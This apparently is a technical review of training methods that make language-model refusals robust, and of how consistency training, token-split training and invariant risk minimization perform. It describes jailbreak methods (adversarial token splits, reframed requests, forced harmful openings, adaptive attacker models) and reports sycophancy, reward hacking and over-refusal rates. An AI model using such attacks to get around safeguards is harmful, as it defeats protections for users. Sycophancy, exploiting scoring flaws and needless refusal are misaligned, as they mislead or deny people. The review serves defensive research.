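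The two methods also change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. Gemini trained with both methods answered 6.6% of harmful requests on average, almost the same as the 5.7% with BCT alone. For refusals, Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT taught the model to detect harm in a way that seldom flags harmless requests but misses many harmful ones. Gemma 2 27B doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since ACT cut its harmful answers from 71% to 14%.

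The target may not have to be the model's own reply. After training on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 11% of the ClearHarm requests, compared with 3% after BCT, but it refused only 12% of the harmless requests in the table's test, compared with 27%. The model's own replies mattered more in the sycophancy experiment, where training on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo cut Gemini's accuracy on MMLU from 90% to 66%, while BCT left it at 89%. Using the model's own replies may therefore help mainly by preserving its abilities.

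### Learning from the model's own attempts

Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT on two Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each paired with a reframed version, and tested on 100 others. On a fixed set of test prompts, the models gave harmful answers to between 32% and 38% of requests before this training. Both methods reduced this to 4% or less, so the fixed set was of little use for comparing them.

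A harder test used an adaptive tester, another language model that reinforcement learning had trained separately against each defended model. It saw the model's replies and revised its wording, with up to 40 tries per request, and a single success counted as a failure of the defence. These are the shares of 83 held-out requests on which the tester succeeded, according to the paper's results section:

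| Model | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 12% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 4% | 1% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | about 0% | about 0% |

OPCT therefore resisted the tester in about 99% of cases or more. Without any defence, the tester succeeded on an average of 97% of requests. The paper's appendix lists higher failure rates for BCT on the Qwen models (17% and 12%), which would make OPCT's advantage larger.

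A model can also pass such a test by losing the ability to answer anything, so the effect on ordinary tasks matters. MATH-500 consists of maths problems, GPQA-Diamond of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval of instructions with checkable requirements:

| Model and test | Before | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, MATH-500** | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| **Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond** | 41% | 39% | 43% |
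| **Qwen3-4B, IFEval** | 84% | 45% | 68% |
| **Qwen3-8B, MATH-500** | 81% | 57% | 59% |
| **Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond** | 57% | 17% | 38% |
| **Qwen3-8B, IFEval** | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500** | 91% | 7% | 88% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA-Diamond** | 63% | 4% | 58% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B, IFEval** | 74% | 10% | 62% |

BCT badly damaged GPT-OSS-20B. The model scored 4% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it mostly failed to choose an option at all. Han and colleagues also report that it refused far more harmless requests. Its perfect record against the adaptive tester is therefore poor evidence of good judgment.

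OPCT did much less damage to that model, but Qwen3-8B lost 22 points on maths and 19 on science, which is more than the "minimal" in the paper's title suggests. None of the three tests measures over-refusal.

Training settings may explain part of the difference between the methods. BCT used a higher learning rate than OPCT, ten times higher on the Qwen models, and made five to nine passes over its fixed replies, while Irpan and colleagues made one. But repeated passes can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate experiment on sycophancy, a single pass of BCT over more than 12,000 pairs lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores on the same three tests by between 15 and 35 points, compared with about 7 for OPCT.

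Part of the reason may be that BCT trains the model on one exact wording. Suppose the frozen copy opens half its refusals with "I'm sorry" and half with "I can't", and the model in training already does the same on the changed prompt. OPCT then has δ = 0 for both openings and changes nothing. BCT trains on a single reply from the frozen copy, so its loss on the opening is −log 0.5 = 0.69, and it keeps pushing the model towards that opening. With each further pass, the model comes closer to memorizing the reply.

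The sycophancy experiment also measured invariance directly, as the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer with and without the user's hint. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 84.3% before training, 84.6% after BCT and 89.5% after OPCT. OPCT's advantage was smaller on the other two models, at 0.7 and 2.7 points. OPCT takes more computing because the model has to write new replies throughout training. For the three refusal models, BCT took about 20 minutes in total and OPCT about 16 hours, on partly different hardware.

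### Matching other parts of the transformer

In June 2026, Gautam, Shah and colleagues, in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more places to match. One method compares the values inside each MLP, using one minus their cosine similarity as the loss. The other compares how each attention head distributes its weight over earlier tokens, using a symmetric relative of KL divergence. They trained five models on harmful requests in various framings. The ClearHarm results, with 100 prompts per model, show no consistent winner:

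| Model | Harmful answered: before | BCT | MLP matching | Attention matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 51% | 61% | 52% | 23% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 49% | 51% | 50% | 24% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 35% | 27% | 36% | 31% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 6% | 8% | 11% | 27% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 36% | 34% | 36% | 30% |

Attention matching halved harmful answers from both Gemma models but more than quadrupled those from Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything beforehand. The paper contradicts itself on whether this comparison included ACT, so these results can't show how ACT compares with the other methods.

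It is unclear why BCT failed here after succeeding earlier. On Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues cut harmful answers on ClearHarm from 76% to 11%, while Gautam and colleagues saw no improvement. The two teams used different training requests, and Gautam and colleagues trained only small sets of added parameters called adapters. Adapters alone can't explain the failure, since Han and colleagues also used them and BCT worked well against harmful requests in their tests. A plausible cause is that one team trained the model harder than the other, but nobody has tested this. BCT's effect on refusals seems to depend heavily on details of the training.

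The methods are easier to compare when the change is in the reply. Gautam and colleagues forced models to start with the opening of a harmful answer, which raised compliance by 52 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 36 in Gemma 3 27B. BCT, together with a small loss term for ordinary refusals, eliminated both increases. Methods that match internal values over the prompt can't learn from pairs that differ only in the reply, because the prompt's vectors are the same whatever follows them and the loss is therefore zero from the start.

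For changes to the request itself, the internal methods seem to work similarly. When Gemma 3 4B was trained against sycophancy, matching the residual stream, the MLPs or the attention weights shifted the model's internal values in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.75 in one middle layer. BCT's shift in that layer was nearly perpendicular to the others, which agrees with the finding by Irpan and colleagues that BCT and ACT work differently.

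### The model copies its own mistakes

All these methods assume that the model responds well to the clean prompt. If it responds badly, training can spread that bad response to reworded prompts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In models that were already sycophantic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 19 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10 points on average, but its results varied so much between runs that the increase could be chance. Irpan and colleagues had found the opposite because their models mostly gave sound answers when the user suggested nothing.

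However, both methods cut by roughly half or more the rate at which models exploited flaws in how a task was scored. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that is stable. Neither method had a reliable effect on models trained to rely on a spurious cue in restaurant reviews. BCT reduced the reliance in 14 of 20 runs and ACT in 6.

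A model that usually refuses can still supply bad targets. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature. The model's decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Overall, 5.9% of the replies complied and 10.9% partly complied, so training targets sampled from the model for similar prompts would include full and partial harmful answers at about those rates. OPCT doesn't depend on a single sampled reply, but it trains the model to match the frozen copy's probabilities, including its chance of answering.

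Filtering removes the bad targets. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in their clean form, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues dropped those that the frozen copy answered. But a person or another model then has to judge which replies are acceptable, so the method now needs labels. The filter also removes the requests the model handles worst, and consistency training can't teach the model to refuse those.

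With grammar, even the choice of clean prompt requires a judgment. The command looks like the obvious choice because models refuse harmful commands most reliably. But Gemma 2 2B also refused harmless requests far more often as commands than as conditionals. If training made this model respond to both forms exactly as it now responds to the chosen one, Klerings and colleagues' figures for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests imply these results:

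| Clean form | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Command for all requests** | 0 | 25 |
| **Conditional for all requests** | 24 | 8 |
| **Command if harmful, conditional if harmless** | 0 | 8 |

Using one form as the standard for all the others makes the model consistent, but it then has all the faults of that form. The last row is much better, but it requires trainers to know already which requests are harmful. They could take those labels from existing safety data, which usually includes them, and use consistency training to spread the right response to other forms.

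### The pairs decide what the model ignores

Consistency training can teach a model to ignore a change only if the training pairs contain that change or something similar enough for the training to generalize. There is some evidence that it does generalize. In the original BCT experiments, training against one kind of misleading hint also reduced the effect of eight others. Models trained with OPCT also withstood new wordings from an adaptive tester, although the tester took its examples from the same broad family of framings as the training data.

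Most of this evidence concerns hints and framings, which add a lot of text to a request. None of these experiments shows that training a model on framings would make it less sensitive to grammar or punctuation. The method should be easy to extend to such changes, because BCT and OPCT need only two prompts that should get the same response, and software can turn a command into a question. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) already applies the method to different ways of splitting the same prompt into tokens. Researchers could check whether it works for grammar by again training on seven forms and testing on the eighth.

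Training a model to answer two requests alike does harm if they differ in meaning, because it teaches the model to ignore a difference that might matter. For example, a request for instructions and a past-tense question about the same subject may deserve different responses, and training on them as a pair would teach the model to refuse questions about history. Automatic rewording makes such pairs common. About one in six of the indirect questions that Zhou and colleagues used had lost the original intent, so reworded pairs need a check on meaning before training.

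## What happens when the text stays the same and only its tokens change?

Retokenization changes how a text is split into tokens but keeps every character the same, so researchers don't have to check for changes in meaning as they do with reworded pairs. If a model refuses a request under one split and answers it under another, the cause can't be the meaning, grammar or punctuation.

The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, give the example of "probable", which may have its own token but can also be spelled with "prob" and "able" if the vocabulary contains both. The split that a model's tokenizer normally produces is called the canonical tokenization, and models learn almost entirely from text split this way. The number of other splits grows exponentially with the text's length. Geh,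 Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 splits of the word "Tokens" in Llama 2's vocabulary and more than 10²⁶⁷ of their paper's abstract.

If decode(t) is the text that a token sequence t spells, the valid splits of a text x are

T(x) = {t : decode(t) = x}.

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) call a model f invariant to tokenization if f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two splits t₁ and t₂ in T(x), the set of ways to split the text x into tokens.

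Most chat products split the user's text into tokens themselves, so ordinary users can't choose the tokens. Unusual splits can still arise by accident. A model may write a word in pieces that its tokenizer would have merged. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that, as a result, when software passes a model's reply back to it as text, the model doesn't always receive the tokens it originally wrote. Developers also sometimes change a tokenizer after pretraining, which splits familiar text in unfamiliar ways.

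### Understanding survives better than refusal

Models keep most of their performance when text is split into tokens in ways they never saw in training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the text split at random. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

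Models seem to handle text split into single characters by putting the words back together. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed models single characters and could read 51% to 97% of the original tokens from the vectors at the best layer. When they removed these rebuilt words from the early layers onwards, the models got much worse at answering questions, so the models were using them.

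Random token splits do less harm in English than in many other languages. Across the 27 languages that Ghosh and Jyothi tested, these splits cut average scores by about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. The loss was greater in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

Splitting a harmful request into tokens in an unusual way can also make a model less likely to refuse it. In November 2026, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob examined this weakness in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* and trained models to resist it.

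They first measured the effect of a single split, using harmless sentences and the base version of OLMo 2 7B. Most splits had little effect. The median split made the expected continuation about 10% less likely, and 39% of splits made it more likely. But in a sentence about a river carving a canyon, splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" made the continuation about 56 times less likely. A model that handles random splits well on average can therefore still have a few serious weak points.

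### Splitting the prompt or splitting the reply

Training on unusual splits is an obvious remedy, and researchers had already tried it for other purposes. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) randomly split tokens during training to teach models how words are spelled. For example, they split "example" into "exam" and "ple". In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found that random splits reduced a small Llama model's accuracy on word puzzles by 29.8%, and that fine-tuning on such splits prevented most of the loss.

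StochasTok also splits the text that the model learns to predict. Wolf and colleagues prove that this raises the lowest loss the model can reach, whereas splitting only the prompt does not.

Let q(t | x) be the probability that training uses split t for text x. The model's probability for the text, P(x), is the sum of P(t) over all its splits. If the model has to predict randomly split text, its average loss is

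E[−log P(t)] = E[−log P(x)] + E[H(q(· | x))] + E[KL(q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))].

The first term is the loss on the text itself. The entropy H measures how unpredictable the split is. The last term is zero only if the model reproduces the random splitting exactly.

The proof starts from the fact that each token sequence spells only one text, so P(t) = P(x) · P(t | x). It follows that

−log P(t) = −log P(x) − log q(t | x) + log[q(t | x) / P(t | x)],

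and averaging over q gives the three terms above. KL divergence is never negative, so random splitting adds at least H to the loss. If training leaves "example" whole half the time and splits it into "exam" and "ple" the other half, H is log 2, or 0.69, however well the model predicts the word. To reach even that minimum, the model must learn to write "exam" and "ple" half the time.

The second proposition covers a prompt z with a reply x. Training splits the prompt at random into t_z but keeps the reply's canonical tokens, c(x). The average loss on the reply is then

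E[−log P(c(x) | t_z)] = H(x | z) + E[KL(μ(· | z) ‖ P(· | t_z))] + E[−log P(c(x) | x, t_z)],

where μ is the true distribution of replies. H(x | z) is the uncertainty about the reply that remains when the prompt is known, and no model can remove it. The second term is zero if the model gives every reply its true probability whatever the split, and the third is zero if it always writes in canonical tokens. The minimum is therefore H(x | z), the same as in ordinary training. The random split depends only on the prompt's text, so it adds no information about the right reply and takes none away.

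Splitting prompts is therefore a form of data augmentation that always preserves the label, which paraphrasing can't guarantee. But the proposition describes the best possible model, and a real model with limited size and data can still lose abilities during training.

An experiment supports the first proposition. After training on heavily split prompts and replies, OLMo 2 7B wrote 42% to 92% of its tokens in non-canonical form, depending on the setting. When only the prompts were split, that share stayed below 0.1%.

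### Matching outputs or internal values

Wolf and colleagues applied consistency training to prompts split into tokens in unusual ways, again using a frozen copy of the model as the standard. For each prompt, they drew eight random splits, which had on average 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical split. They kept the canonical tokens for the template markers.

The output objective compares the two models' predictions along a reply y that the frozen copy wrote to the canonical prompt c:

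D_out(t) = Σⱼ KL( p₀(· | c, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | t, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) ).

Here p₀ is the frozen copy and p_θ is the model being trained. The BCT loss is a simpler version that uses only the tokens the frozen copy generated.

The representation objective compares vectors, as ACT does, at the last template marker. With h(t, l) for the vector at that marker in layer l,

D_rep(t) = average over l of ‖h_θ(t, l) − h₀(c, l)‖² / ‖h₀(c, l)‖².

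The division stops later layers, whose vectors are longer, from dominating the loss. Another version also compares the vectors along the reply.

Like ACT, the representation objective weights every direction equally. The output objective penalizes a small difference δ between the final-layer vectors by roughly ½ δᵀGδ, where G measures how strongly each direction affects the next token's probabilities.

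Either way, the total loss for a prompt is

L = (D(c) + D(t₁) + D(t₂)) / 3,

where t₁ and t₂ are the two splits with the highest loss among the eight. D(c) keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the frozen copy's. Averaging over all eight splits gave about the same safety but took more computing.

### Results on OLMo 2 7B

About 28% of the training prompts were harmful requests, and the rest were ordinary instructions. For the test, the researchers searched for adversarial splits of 200 new harmful requests, separately against each model. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, judged the results:

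| Training | Harmful requests answered, adversarial splits | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| **Consistency training on canonical prompts only** | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| **StochasTok, light splitting** | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| **Ordinary fine-tuning on split prompts** | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| **Output objective, simpler version** | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| **Output objective** | 2.0% | 6.8% |
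| **Representation objective** | 3.8% | 6.4% |

All four methods that trained on heavily split prompts cut harmful answers by a factor of ten or more. The last two rows are averages over three training runs. Individual runs of the representation objective ranged from 1% to 8%, so the small differences between these methods mean little.

The difference in over-refusal is less certain than it looks in the table. The 23.5% for ordinary fine-tuning comes from one run, and two others gave 9.2% and 11.0%. In the run that gave 23.5%, the output objective's figure was 9.7%, not 6.8%. Consistency training probably causes fewer needless refusals than ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference is not threefold.

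Consistency training has a clearer advantage in preserving the model's abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 18.5 points on IFEval. A version of the simpler output objective that averaged over all the splits lowered them by only 1.5 and 5.4 points, respectively. The two methods differed only in the replies to harmless prompts, which came from an existing dataset in ordinary fine-tuning and from the model itself in consistency training. Irpan and colleagues had also found that training on a model's own replies preserves its abilities.

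Llama Guard, the judge, probably overstates all the rates of harmful answers. In a sample of 56 replies it had flagged, a person judged only 39 to be harmful. A second automatic judge gave lower rates for every model, but every trained model still did better than the untrained one.

### What the training data must contain

Changing one ingredient at a time showed that the output objective depends on the depth of the splits. The model answered 16.5% of the harmful requests with shallow splits (1.28 times the canonical number of tokens), compared with 2.0% with deep splits.

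Harmful prompts were essential to the training. After training on harmless prompts alone, the model still answered 31.5% of the harmful prompts, even though that training had removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer vectors for unusual and canonical splits of harmful prompts. The remaining quarter must have included much of what refusal depends on, so a large fall in the average distance is poor evidence that refusals no longer depend on how the text is split.

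Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse too often. It refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions, up from 3.0%, and 61.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. This supports Irpan and colleagues' expectation that harmless examples would limit over-refusal, though they changed prompts in a different way. The exact share of harmful prompts seems to matter less. With the representation objective, the rate of harmful answers under adversarial splits was between 1.5% and 3.5% at harmful shares of 10%, 29% and 50%.

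More splits can't replace more prompts. Wolf and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on fewer distinct prompts, either keeping eight splits of each or adding enough splits to make up the original number of examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered under adversarial splits, which was 39.4% before training. These runs used the version of the representation objective that also compares vectors along the reply:

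| Distinct prompts | Output, eight splits | Output, extra splits | Representation, eight splits | Representation, extra splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 2.2% | – | 1.3% | – |
| **Half** | 5.9% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| **A quarter** | 5.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| **An eighth** | 6.0% | 20.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

With an eighth of the prompts, the extra splits made the output objective much less effective. The model's GSM8K score also fell by 26 points, compared with 16 without the extra splits and 7.5 with the full set of prompts. This fits the second proposition, since a new split carries no new information about the right reply. The representation objective hardly depended on the number of prompts. One possible reason is that fitting a few prompts harder under the output objective changes the directions the model uses for other tasks, but the researchers didn't test this. Each figure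 comes from a single training run.

### What unusual splits do to the refusal signal

To see what goes wrong inside OLMo 2 7B, the researchers trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using the untrained model's vectors at the last template marker. A second probe sorted harmful prompts into six topics. Both learned from canonical splits only. The researchers then applied them to 63 new harmful prompts:

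| Split | Classified as harmful | Topic identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Canonical** | 100% | 76.2% |
| **Random, equally deep** | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| **Adversarial** | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splits weakened both the signal that normally accompanies refusal and the signal for a request's topic. Adversarial splits weakened the refusal signal much further but did no extra damage to the topic signal. For comparison, always guessing the most common topic would give 35% accuracy. The model still carried information about a request's topic after largely losing the refusal signal.

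Klerings and colleagues' probe, by contrast, stayed stable when the grammar changed. It averaged the vectors from every position in the request, whereas this probe uses only the vector at the marker where Zhao and colleagues found that vectors group by whether the model refuses rather than by whether the request is harmful. The model may therefore still represent the harm at earlier positions.

After consistency training on mixed prompts, the same probe classified 92.1% of the adversarially split prompts as harmful when training used the output objective, and 98.4% when it used the representation objective. After training on harmless prompts alone, the probe classified only 33.3% as harmful. The probe was fitted before any of this training, so the recovered signal must lie along much the same directions as before.

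These figures cover only harmful prompts. A model that learned to treat every unusual split as a sign of harm would score just as well, and the over-refusal tests don't rule this out because they used canonical splits. Including harmless split prompts in the training should discourage it, but testing for it directly would mean giving the trained models harmless requests in unusual splits.

Wolf and colleagues also argue that adversarial splits remove the signal from the untrained model rather than move it to another direction, because a newly fitted probe did no better than the original. But they fitted both probes to the same model's vectors for canonical prompts, so the two were bound to agree. A probe trained on unusual splits could find a signal that had moved.

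Steering gives stronger evidence about the later steps. The researchers took 80 adversarially split prompts that the untrained model had answered harmfully and added a refusal direction to the model's vectors. The model then refused 78.7% of the prompts and gave harmful answers to 5.0%. A random direction of the same length caused no refusals. The mechanism that produces refusals therefore still works under an unusual split, but these prompts don't trigger it. In an earlier version of the experiment, the same direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts, so adding it is not a remedy.

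### Does the training help with other changes?

Zheng and colleagues suggested that models read unusual splits as misspelled words. If so, training on splits should also help with real spelling mistakes, and it did. Random spelling errors raised the untrained OLMo model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 19.5%. Training with the output objective lowered that rate to 0%, and training with the representation objective lowered it to 1.0%. Training on harmless prompts alone raised it to 26.5%. The output objective did not make the model refuse more misspelled ordinary instructions, but it raised refusals of misspelled XSTest prompts by 6.4 points.

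Attacks that change the text in other ways gave mixed results. One of them adds text to the request, and its success rates were:

| Model | Before training | Output | Representation | Representation, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 7B** | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% | 74.5% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 29.5% |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% | 76.0% |

Only the representation objective at the last marker helped all three models, and the result for Gemma is doubtful. After that training, 41% of Gemma's replies to this attack were nonsense, such as a single token repeated many times. The researchers reasonably didn't count these as harmful, but a model that produces so much nonsense hasn't learned to refuse. With the judge's original verdicts, the rate of harmful replies would have been 64.0%, higher than before training.

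No test covered grammar, so it remains unknown whether a model trained this way would treat a command and a conditional more alike. The spelling result is somewhat encouraging, but spelling errors are much more similar to unusual token splits than grammatical changes are.

The loss of ability also depends on the model. These are the changes in benchmark scores, in percentage points:

| Model and objective | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
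|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 7B, output** | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| **OLMo 2 7B, representation** | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| **OLMo 2 7B, representation with reply** | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B, output** | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B, representation** | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B, representation with reply** | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| **Gemma 3 4B, output** | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
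| **Gemma 3 4B, representation** | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| **Gemma 3 4B, representation with reply** | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

The objective that transferred best did the most damage to the two smaller models. Also comparing vectors along the reply avoided most of that damage. On Llama, this protected just as well against adversarial splits, reducing harmful answers from 32.0% to 0.5%. On Gemma, it reduced them from 38.5% to 9.5%.

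Over-refusal also rose in some cases. Llama 3.2 3B refused 6% of the safe XSTest prompts before training, 19% after training with the output objective, and 11% and 18% after training with the two versions of the representation objective.

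## Can causal methods separate the meaning of a request from its form?

Rewordings, consistency training and training on token splits all require someone to choose which changes the model should learn to ignore. Causal methods try to identify which features should affect the decision, either from the data or from the model's internal values.

Causal feature learning groups inputs by what happens when someone changes them, not by what they merely go with. Let Y be whether a full answer to a request would do harm. Two forms of request, z and z′, belong in the same group if

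P(Y | do(z)) = P(Y | do(z′)),

where do(z) means that someone puts requests into form z, instead of finding them in that form. Take the earlier training set of 100 harmful commands, 60 harmless commands and 40 harmless questions. Of the requests found as commands, 62.5% are harmful, and of those found as questions, none are. But if someone rewrote all 200 as commands, half would be harmful, and the same is true if they rewrote them all as questions. Commands and questions therefore belong in one group, although the data seems to separate them.

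*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) quotes the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a relationship is causal if and only if it stays the same under some appropriate set of interventions. Editing a request to create a counterfactual pair is one such intervention. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to avoid the need for such edits by comparing datasets that differ.

### Looking for what stays the same

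In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) explain the idea with photographs of cows and camels. If most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. Suppose 80% of the cows in one collection stand on grass and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies between the collections, but the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Trainers would normally mix the two collections, which removes this clue about which link the model should rely on.

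IRM therefore keeps the collections apart and calls them environments. It looks for a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w on top of it that solve

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimize Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄ in every environment e.

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The condition means that, for a given representation, the same classifier minimizes the loss in every environment. Minimizing the loss in the worst environment can still favour a misleading feature, because it amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the losses, as Arjovsky and colleagues prove.

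The constrained problem is hard to solve, so they also give a practical version, IRMv1. Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The loss is

L = Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope is negative in an environment where a cue is unusually reliable, because the model could lower its loss there by being more confident, and positive where the cue is less reliable. The penalty is zero only if the model's confidence is right in every environment, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

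### A thought experiment with commands

Suppose trainers have two sets of requests, and half the requests in each set are harmful. In set A, 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones are commands. In set B, those shares are 70% and 30%. The remaining requests in both sets are questions. In both sets, the model reads a request's meaning correctly 75% of the time, independently of the request's form.

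A model could base its probability of refusal on form, on meaning, or on both. With the weights that ordinary training would choose in each case, the results are:

| Refusal based on | Loss, A and B together | Slope in A | Slope in B | Total with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 4.84 |
| **Meaning** | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 |
| **Both** | 0.83 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 2.35 |

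Ordinary training would use both form and meaning, and give more weight to form because form is right 80% of the time on average. The model would then assign every harmful question a higher probability of being harmless than harmful. With the penalty, the rule based on meaning has the lowest total of the three rules, and it catches 75% of harmful requests in either form.

IRM needed two sets in which the link between commands and harm differed, but no one had to identify commands as the problem beforehand. If harmful requests were as likely to be commands in set B as in set A, and the same were true of harmless requests, both slopes would be zero for every rule in the table and IRM would give the same result as ordinary training.

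### How form can survive the penalty

Add a second cue to the same two sets, such as whether a request lacks a closing full stop. Let this cue point to the right response 70% of the time in set A and 90% in set B, independently of the first cue:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| **Command cue right** | 90% | 70% |
| **Punctuation cue right** | 70% | 90% |
| **Both right** | 63% | 63% |
| **One right, one wrong** | 34% | 34% |
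| **Both wrong** | 3% | 3% |

Each cue's reliability varies between the sets, but the reliability of the two together does not. A model that counts the cues pointing to harm has a penalty of zero and a loss of 0.72, lower than the 1.12 for a model that relies on meaning. IRM would therefore select the counting rule, even though it ignores what the request asks for. A third set in which each cue is right 60% of the time would show that this rule's reliability also varies, because the odds that two agreeing cues are right would fall from 21:1 to about 2:1.

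Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the input is a linear mixture of stable features and features that vary with the environment. IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise its solution relies on varying features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower loss than the right one. More examples from the same environments would not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data from each.

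Their result for non-linear models is worse. There is always a predictor that nearly minimizes the penalized loss and behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training data, but relies on the misleading features in new environments that are different enough. If those features now indicate the wrong answer, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, so training might still find a better one, but the penalty does little to favor it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the results to several of IRM's successors.

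Refusals are difficult on both counts. Requests differ in grammar, tone, punctuation, layout and many other ways, so trainers would need many suitable sets. Language models are also far from linear.

IRM's penalty can also fail when meaning completely determines the right response, as it ideally does for refusals. Let M be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and let C be 1 for a command and −1 for a question. A model that refuses when s(2M + C) is positive is always right, because M outweighs C. As s grows, the loss and its slopes approach zero in every environment, so the penalty never removes the weight on form. If the model then detects the harm in a disguised question only weakly, with M at 0.4, the score is s(0.8 − 1), which is negative, and the model answers. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes an extension of IRM for this situation that also limits how much information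 the representation can carry.

### IRM on text

In November 2026, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three tasks: judging whether book reviews are helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. They created misleading cues in three ways. The label could produce the cue, a hidden common cause could affect both, or the researchers could select examples in which the two agreed. Each cue was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and in the test data it pointed the wrong way. The table gives accuracy on that data after ordinary training and after IRM:

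| Source of the misleading cue | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label produces cue** | 12% → 67% | 42% → 80% | 15% → 73% |
| **Common cause** | 50% → 64% | 24% → 70% | 62% → 69% |
| **Selection** | 54% → 72% | 76% → 84% | 21% → 70% |

IRM was better in all nine tests, but it lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points on data like the training data. The selection results matter most for refusals, since people may have gathered harmful examples that happened to be commands.

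The results for a common cause are less secure than they look. In the paper's separate search for a good value of λ, ordinary training beat the best IRM setting by about 1 to 3 points in all 12 common-cause tests, although the text describes IRM as consistently ahead. The researchers also chose λ by measuring accuracy on data with the cue reversed, and real trainers would not have that data.

The set-up suited IRM in other ways. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the language model, DistilBERT, and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. With two environments and essentially one varying cue, the set-up is close to the favourable case in the linear theorem. They leave fully trained language models to future work.

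They also tested a naturally occurring cue, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other, and the link was reversed in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. The gain was larger for similar professions, where models are more likely to rely on gender.

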